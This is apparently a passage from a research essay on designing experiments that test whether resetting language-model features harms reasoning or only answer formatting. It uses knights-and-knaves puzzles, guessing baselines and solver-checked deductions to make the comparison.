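Knights-and-knaves puzzles allow a test that uses their size. Suppose that resetting the features makes the model 10 percent less likely to give a readable answer. Accuracy then falls by the same proportion on short and long puzzles. Now suppose instead that the reset lowers the reliability of each deduction from 98 to 95 percent. If the model needs every deduction to be right, the scores are

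| Deductions needed | Before the reset | After the reset | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| 12 | 78% | 54% | 31% |

A relative loss that grows with the number of deductions suggests that the mediated gain is reasoning, while a constant loss suggests formatting. Longer puzzles also need longer answers, so a low token limit could produce the same growth. The limit has to be high enough for the longest answers.

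Guessing matters for small puzzles. With three people there are eight ways to assign the roles, so a model that guesses but always gives a complete answer would solve 12.5 percent. A base model that often gives no complete answer could improve to that level just by finishing its answers. Reporting the gain separately for each puzzle size, next to the score from guessing, would show whether the gain could have come from this.

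For logic puzzles, a solver program can also check whether each statement in the model's solution follows from the clues and the earlier statements. If the reset makes valid deductions less common, that is direct evidence about reasoning. If the deductions remain valid and only the final answer goes missing, format or completeness is the better explanation.

Even a loss of valid deductions would show only that the features help with logic. To support the claim that math and logic share the reasoning, the same reset should also cause the same kind of mistake in both. If it makes the model leave out a condition in an algebra problem, it should also make the model leave out a clue in a puzzle and an edge case in a program. Removing Du and colleagues' set R corrupts the numbers in math solutions but doesn't affect accuracy on logic, so it meets only the math half of this test. No published experiment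 appears to have found features whose reset causes the same kind of mistake in both math and logic.
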